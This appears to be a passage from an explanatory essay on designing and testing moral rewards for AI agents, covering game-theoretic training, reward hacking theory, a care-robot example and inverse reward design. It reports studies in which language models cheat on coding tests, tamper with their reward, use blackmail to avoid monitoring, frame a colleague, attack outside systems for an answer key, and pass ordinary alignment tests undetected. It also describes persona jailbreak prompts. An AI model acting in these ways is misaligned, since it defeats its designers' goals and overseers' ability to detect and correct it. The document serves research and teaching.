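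- The *game* reward is the model's own points.
- The *deontological* reward is −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- The *utilitarian* reward is both players' points added together.
- The combined reward is the model's own points plus the deontological penalty.

Any answer other than the two permitted moves scored −6.

In a single round, defecting gains the model exactly 1 point, whatever the opponent does. In the combined reward, any penalty above 1 would therefore be enough to deter the model from defecting against a cooperator, and 3 is well above that. Under the deontological reward alone, a penalty of 3 and a penalty of 300 favour the same moves. Cooperating always raises the joint total by 2, so the utilitarian reward always favours cooperating.

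The trained models mostly behaved as these sums predict. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, the model with the game reward learned to defect. This was selfish but also unwise, because mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round and mutual defection earns each only 1. Training presumably rewarded each move separately, so the model never learned that defecting would make the opponent defect next. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. It also came to prefer cooperating in general, which its reward didn't require. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators.

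Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with new names for the moves. The deontological model still followed its rule almost every time. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where defecting would have given the players a higher total. In training, cooperating had always produced the highest total, so a model that had learned to always cooperate received the same reward as one that had learned to maximise the total. When the team swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that they had also learned which word to output.

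*Pedagogical Games* reports that this kind of training can carry over much further. Language models trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. But this happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Two-player games of reciprocity, the family that includes the prisoner's dilemma, didn't have this effect. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

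### Rewarding moral reasoning

A model that has learned to output "action1" may not have learned why cooperating is right. *MoralReason*, which trains models on one moral theory at a time, therefore rewards the reasoning as well as the choice. Each of its dilemmas has two options, such as killing or sparing a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled which option each theory favours. In this case it assigned killing to utilitarianism and sparing to deontology and virtue ethics.

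The model gets 3 points for choosing the option the theory favours, −1 for choosing the other and −3 if its choice is unclear. It also gets 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that is on a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2. *MoralReason* argues that the keywords can't outweigh the choice, and the arithmetic supports this, since a wrong choice with the full keyword bonus scores 1, less than the 3 points for a right choice with no keywords.

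But the team trains with GRPO, which compares each answer only with others to the same dilemma, here in groups of four. If all four clearly make the same choice, their rewards differ only because of the keywords, and normalising the rewards magnifies even a small difference. The reward function also penalises an unclear choice more than a confident wrong one, even though the researchers selected these dilemmas because people disagree about them.

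The team trained a model with four billion parameters on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. A score between 0 and 1 measured how strongly its choices matched the chosen theory compared with the other two. Utilitarian training raised this score from 0.21 to 0.96 and deontological training from 0.21 to 0.66. The untrained model already scored 0.59 for virtue ethics, and training on that theory only lowered the score. The 0.96 and 0.66 are the best scores at any point in training, picked using the test dilemmas themselves, so they are probably somewhat too high. The deontological score fell after its peak.

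Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, brought the two approaches together. The setting is again the prisoner's dilemma, and the reward is

$$R = R_{env} + 0.5\,R_{reasoning}$$

$R_{env}$ is the model's points in the game. $R_{reasoning}$ is a score from 0 to 4 given by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judges whether the reasoning follows duty-based ethics, is of good quality, supports the chosen move and is an attempt to game the score. With the payoffs in the table above, defecting gains 1 point, so cooperating earns a higher total reward only if the judge scores the reasoning for defecting more than 2 points lower. A second version replaces the judge with a reward for the move itself, also weighted at 0.5, and a third uses only the game's points.

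Singh trained Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and tested whether they would still behave well under *persona attacks*, which are instructions to play someone unscrupulous. One attack tells the model to play Lord Varys, the spymaster from *Game of Thrones*, and another a renowned economist who has proved that moral reasoning is a bias. Singh then gave the models short stories, each with four possible actions scored from 0 to 1 for how unethical they were.

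The largest experiment used the 27-billion-parameter model and 205 stories. For all the trained versions in this table, a quarter of the training episodes also included personas, but none included Varys.

| Reward during training | Score without attack | Average rise under five attacks | Score when playing Varys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random number from 0 to 4 | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
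| Reward for the move | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Reward for the reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

The random-reward control shows that extra training and exposure to personas weren't enough, and that the content of the judge's scores mattered. Both moral rewards greatly reduced the effect of the attacks, although playing Varys still made the model behave much worse.

The result for the other moral reward is stranger, because the untrained model already cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds and only 10 of 3,040 answers earned a moral reward for the move. Singh suggests that a few rewards in a consistent direction may be enough to change a model, but acknowledges that any equally rare reward might have done the same.

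The gains were less certain in the smaller models. At 9 billion parameters, both moral rewards protected against most personas but not against Varys. The Llama results were in the same direction, but the differences were too small to be reliable. The 27-billion-parameter model also became worse at judging right and wrong in the abstract. On 200 questions from ETHICS, a standard test of moral judgement, its accuracy fell from 78 to 66.5 per cent with either moral reward. Its answers were still readable, so its judgements about which actions were wrong had changed.

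Nobody has checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements. A model could raise its score by citing ethical theories that Claude favours or by adopting Claude's moral views. The stories offer some protection against this, because their scores depend on the action the model picks, not on how well it argues. But those scores are a plain average of harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, so a rise of 0.1 in selfishness counts as much as the same rise in harm. The scores also come from a single research group, and Singh didn't measure how often the people who assigned them agreed.

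## What happens when an agent exploits a faulty moral reward?

*Reward hacking* is earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A language model would be reward hacking if it raised its moral score by citing the theories its judge favours, without behaving any better. The park robot that collected a bonus each time it binned the same litter was also reward hacking. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well. The exploit it learns depends on the designer's mistake.

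### One care robot, three faults

Suppose a care robot looks after a frail resident at night. When the resident wants to get up, the robot can help, which carries a 2 per cent risk of a fall over the night. It can also raise the bed rails, which prevents falls but traps the resident for eight hours. The designer believes, on reflection, that a fall is worth −100 points and an hour of confinement −4. On that scale, helping is worth −2 and raising the rails −32, so the robot should help. But the designer could make any of these mistakes in writing the reward:

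- Confinement is missing. The designer penalises falls and doesn't think of the rails.
- A stand-in replaces confinement. The designer deducts 4 points for every hour that a sensor shows the rails up, and the robot discovers that it can leave them down and park a heavy table against the bed.
- Confinement has the wrong weight. The designer deducts 0.2 points an hour instead of 4.

| What the robot does | True value | Confinement missing | Rail sensor as stand-in | Wrong weight |
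|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the resident up | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Raises the rails | −32 | 0 | −32 | −1.6 |
| Blocks the bed with a table | −32 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

Under each faulty reward, the robot scores highest by trapping the resident. The wrong weight is the easiest to repair, since any figure above 0.25 an hour makes helping the best option. A designer who wrote 1 instead of 4 might never notice, because the mistake would matter only with a frailer resident. If the risk of a fall were 10 per cent, helping would score −10 and raising the rails −8, so the robot would raise them. Changing the weight doesn't fix the stand-in, because the table scores 0 however many points an hour the designer deducts for raised rails.

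More training makes the robot better at finding whatever scores highest. If the weight is wrong but still above the threshold, this improves its behavior. If the reward leaves out confinement, the robot will probably find the rails early, and further training makes it use them more reliably. The stand-in is the most misleading fault, because a robot that hasn't yet discovered the table helps the resident up and looks well behaved. When it discovers the table, its score rises by 2 points a night and the true value falls by 30.

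### When is a faulty reward safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call the written reward the *proxy* and the one the designer really wants the *true reward*. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

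where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy improves one return and worsens the other. All three faulty rewards for the care robot are hackable, because switching from helping to the table raises the score and lowers the true value.

Some simplifications are safe. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic reverses it by ranking the attic above the other two rooms combined. Simplified weights can also be safe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy can safely give 1 point for each. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is unsafe because it ranks the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above the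 kitchen. Roughly, a designer can leave things out if all of them together matter less than any single thing the reward includes. On this basis, a designer could leave small discourtesies out of a moral reward only if a whole night of them mattered less than the smallest harm it penalises.

Even these safe cases disappear once the robot can choose at random. Suppose three ways of caring for the resident are truly worth 0, 6 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 5 and 10. Both scales rank the three options the same way, but a robot that gives the best care with probability 0.55 and the worst otherwise gets 5.5 on each scale. That is less than the middle option's true value of 6 but more than its proxy score of 5. The two rewards avoid every such disagreement if each policy lies at the same fraction of the distance from worst to best on both scales. They then rank all policies the same way,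 which Skalse and colleagues call *equivalent*. The only other possibility is that one of the rewards is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

That argument assumes a robot that picks a whole policy at random and sticks to it. For policies that depend only on the present state, the proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, which makes each reward like a flat slope. If two slopes don't rise in exactly the same direction, some step goes up one and down the other, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can take that step. For the same reason, considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed environment in which every state is reachable, and rewards that don't depend on the past, but it doesn't assume that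 training finds the best policy.

The definition is very strict. It counts the proxy in the example with three kinds of care as hackable, even though the disagreement is worth half a point and an agent that maximised the proxy would end up giving the best care. Skalse and colleagues concede that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot could in theory solve climate change while scoring badly on the dishes, but this is not a realistic concern. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to what a designer wants to know. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if maximising it gives a lower true return than the reference policy does. If the reference is a night nurse who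 helps the resident up, a robot that blocks the bed clearly does worse.

### Nine faulty rewards

The first systematic experiments date from the same period. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin treatment. They trained neural networks of increasing size on each reward and measured the results with a separate "true" reward.

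| Fault | Rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different measure of the same goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, but only in part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The categories don't quite match the care robot's faults. For example, the second row includes a pandemic reward that leaves out the political cost of restrictions, although its fault is a missing term.

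In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp instead. This kept the average speed high because most cars were on the highway, but people on the ramp were stuck. Testing the smaller networks would not have revealed this problem. Checking the correlation between the two rewards might have, because they tended to move in opposite directions. But this was the only case with a negative correlation, and the true reward also fell in several other cases.

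Wrong weights did the least damage, but the table understates the damage they did. In the Atari game, one proxy reward penalised jerky flying too lightly. Larger networks trained with this proxy did no worse on the true reward, but as training went on, the true reward first rose and then fell.

The insulin case raises a different problem, because nobody can say whether an agent is hacking a moral reward without first deciding what the true moral reward is. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost 32 cents, so the extra insulin would save money only if it took fewer than about 4,200 units to prevent each visit. It took more, so Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment, but a patient who cared more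 about health than money would call it good treatment.

Learned rewards have the same problem. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a simulated car that was supposed to learn utilitarian choices from human raters, who tended to reward apparent heroism instead of the best outcome. The car's accuracy levelled off near 50 per cent, compared with a peak of 90.3 per cent when it trained on the simulation's own reward. The learned reward stopped rising while the true utility kept falling. The paper calls the raters' standard normatively incorrect, which it is for a utilitarian, but the raters may not have been utilitarians.

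### Cheating in current language models

Language models that write code are usually rewarded in training when their programs pass a set of tests. The tests are meant to show that a program solves the problem, but a model can sometimes pass them without solving it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models took such shortcuts in tasks with software tools, and found rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the rate was only 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the model that was trained by reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero. This suggests that the training increased the shortcuts, but it is only one pair of models, and the survey does not infer a general effect of scale from it.

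Newer models still have this problem. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier coding models unseen problems in an environment sealed so that the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to look for the answer instead of solving the problem, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a habit the models learned in training environments where looking for the answer had worked.

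A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also learn more serious misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models trained in exploitable programming environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote incorrect tests for 103 programming problems, so that an honest solution would fail, and the instructions hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100 per cent of the time.

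Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could frame a colleague for a legal violation. An automated auditor scored eight further kinds of misconduct. The average over all ten measures was between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs without a countermeasure. The average rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

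Some models were trained with different instructions, which said that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable in this setting. They cheated just as much, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward function was the same with and without these instructions, so what the models learned from it depended partly on whether the instructions presented cheating as wrong. This remedy may not be reliable, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

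Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. After training they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models without the documents, so asking a model about its values would have been a misleading way to predict how it would turn out.

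Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

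### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The agent then works backwards:

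$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the weights the designer wrote, and $w$ is a guess at the weights the designer meant. The term $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average count of each feature, such as squares of grass, that the agent encounters when it follows the written reward in training. So $w \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ is how good that behaviour would be if $w$ were the true reward. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. The designer's assumed skill is $\beta$, and $P(w)$ is how likely the guess seemed beforehand.

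Suppose a robot can reach its target over four squares of grass or by a dirt path that takes two extra steps, each of which loses 1 point. The designer writes a penalty for grass, which sends the robot along the path. The robot considers three equally likely guesses:

| What the designer meant | Chance of writing the grass penalty (β = 1) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grass loses 1 point a square, lava loses nothing | 88% | 47% |
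| Grass loses 1 point a square, lava loses 10 | 88% | 47% |
| Neither matters | 12% | 6% |

If grass matters, taking the path loses 2 points and crossing the grass loses 4, so the chance that the designer writes the penalty is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 88 per cent. The training map has no lava, so this figure is the same whether or not lava matters. The robot therefore becomes fairly sure that grass matters but learns nothing about lava.

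On a new map, crossing one square of lava saves three steps. Crossing gains 3 points under two of the robot's guesses about the reward and loses 7 under the third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible guess, so it goes around. Planning for the average could still send the robot through lava, because a robot that thought lava was as likely to be good as bad would give it an average weight of zero and take the shortcut.

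"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method on grid maps with dirt and grass in training and 5 per cent lava in the test. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In a second experiment, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but one of them mistook lava for the target in the test. The robot that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors identified. A care robot with a rail sensor and a second sensor for whether the resident can get out of bed could likewise distrust its reward table when the two sensors disagree.

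All the robots, including those using this method, did much worse when they relied on a classifier trained only on the known terrains to label each square, because it could mistake lava for the target. The method also requires the robot to solve many planning problems, and the true reward has to be among the guesses.

Another limit matters more for morality. The method protects against situations that the designer didn't foresee, but it assumes that the designer's reward leads to acceptable behavior in the training environment. If the test bedroom had rails and the designer kept a reward that made the robot raise them, the robot would infer that the designer didn't mind it doing so. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption.

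The other limit is that caution works only when the default is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and that its choices depend on which outcome it uses as a zero point. If the zero point is staying where it is, a very uncertain robot will try not to move. That is sensible when the robot is next to lava, but not when a resident is having a seizure and nobody included seizures in the training.

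### Checking a reward before use

Comparing the reward's ranking of sample behaviour with people's is the check with the most direct evidence. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score. Without ties, it is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. The score runs from −1 to 1. In their example, a car gets 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so the reward prefers it to a parked car, while most people wouldn't. The other five pairs agree, so the score is $4/6 = 0.67$.

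This is another form of the crash-rate test for driving rewards, and it works only because someone included the risky car. With just the three certain outcomes, the score is a perfect 1. Even with the risky car included, raising the crash penalty above 90 gives a perfect score, but a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred would still have a higher expected reward than a parked one unless the penalty were above 990. The sample therefore has to include risks as small as those that matter.

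Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who were asked to choose the better of two rewards for the hungry agent described earlier. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time without the score, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the rankings. But the "expert" ranking of 12 runs came from the task's own measure of success, so the study shows that people can use a correct ranking, not whether they could produce one for moral conduct. The score also gives every pair of runs equal weight. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, so a reward that ranked a run that trapped the resident above one that helped, and ordered every other pair correctly, would score 0.97.

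A designer can also vary the weights and see when the behaviour changes, though the evidence for this check is indirect. The Pac-Man agent described earlier almost entirely stopped eating ghosts after a tiny increase in one weight, so a designer who had tried a value on either side would know how close the threshold was. With the care robot, the designer would find the threshold of 0.25 an hour. The check can't reveal a missing term, because there is no weight to vary. In the rail sensor example, the table would end up against the bed whatever the weights, which might prompt the designer to investigate.

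Testing an agent in new environments can reveal that it has learned the peculiarities of its training environment. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a delivery robot that must rescue a drowning person without pushing anyone off a bridge. An agent trained on several rewards learned to wait until the bridge was clear. It saved everyone and pushed nobody, because in that simulation there was always time to wait. It also went to the spot where someone was about to fall in and waited there. Both habits would fail if people drowned faster or fell elsewhere. The thesis didn't test this agent under such conditions because the agent's training method can't handle them.

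Designers can also compare a new agent with an older one they trust. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors that flag large differences in behaviour. In the best case, a detector had an 89 per cent chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. But each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, where random guessing would score 50 per cent.

Testing an agent in new environments helps only if they provide the same incentive to misbehave as training did. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, at points during training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. Qi and colleagues trained a model that appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a reward for misconduct, and they found it very hard to detect any problem with ordinary alignment tests.
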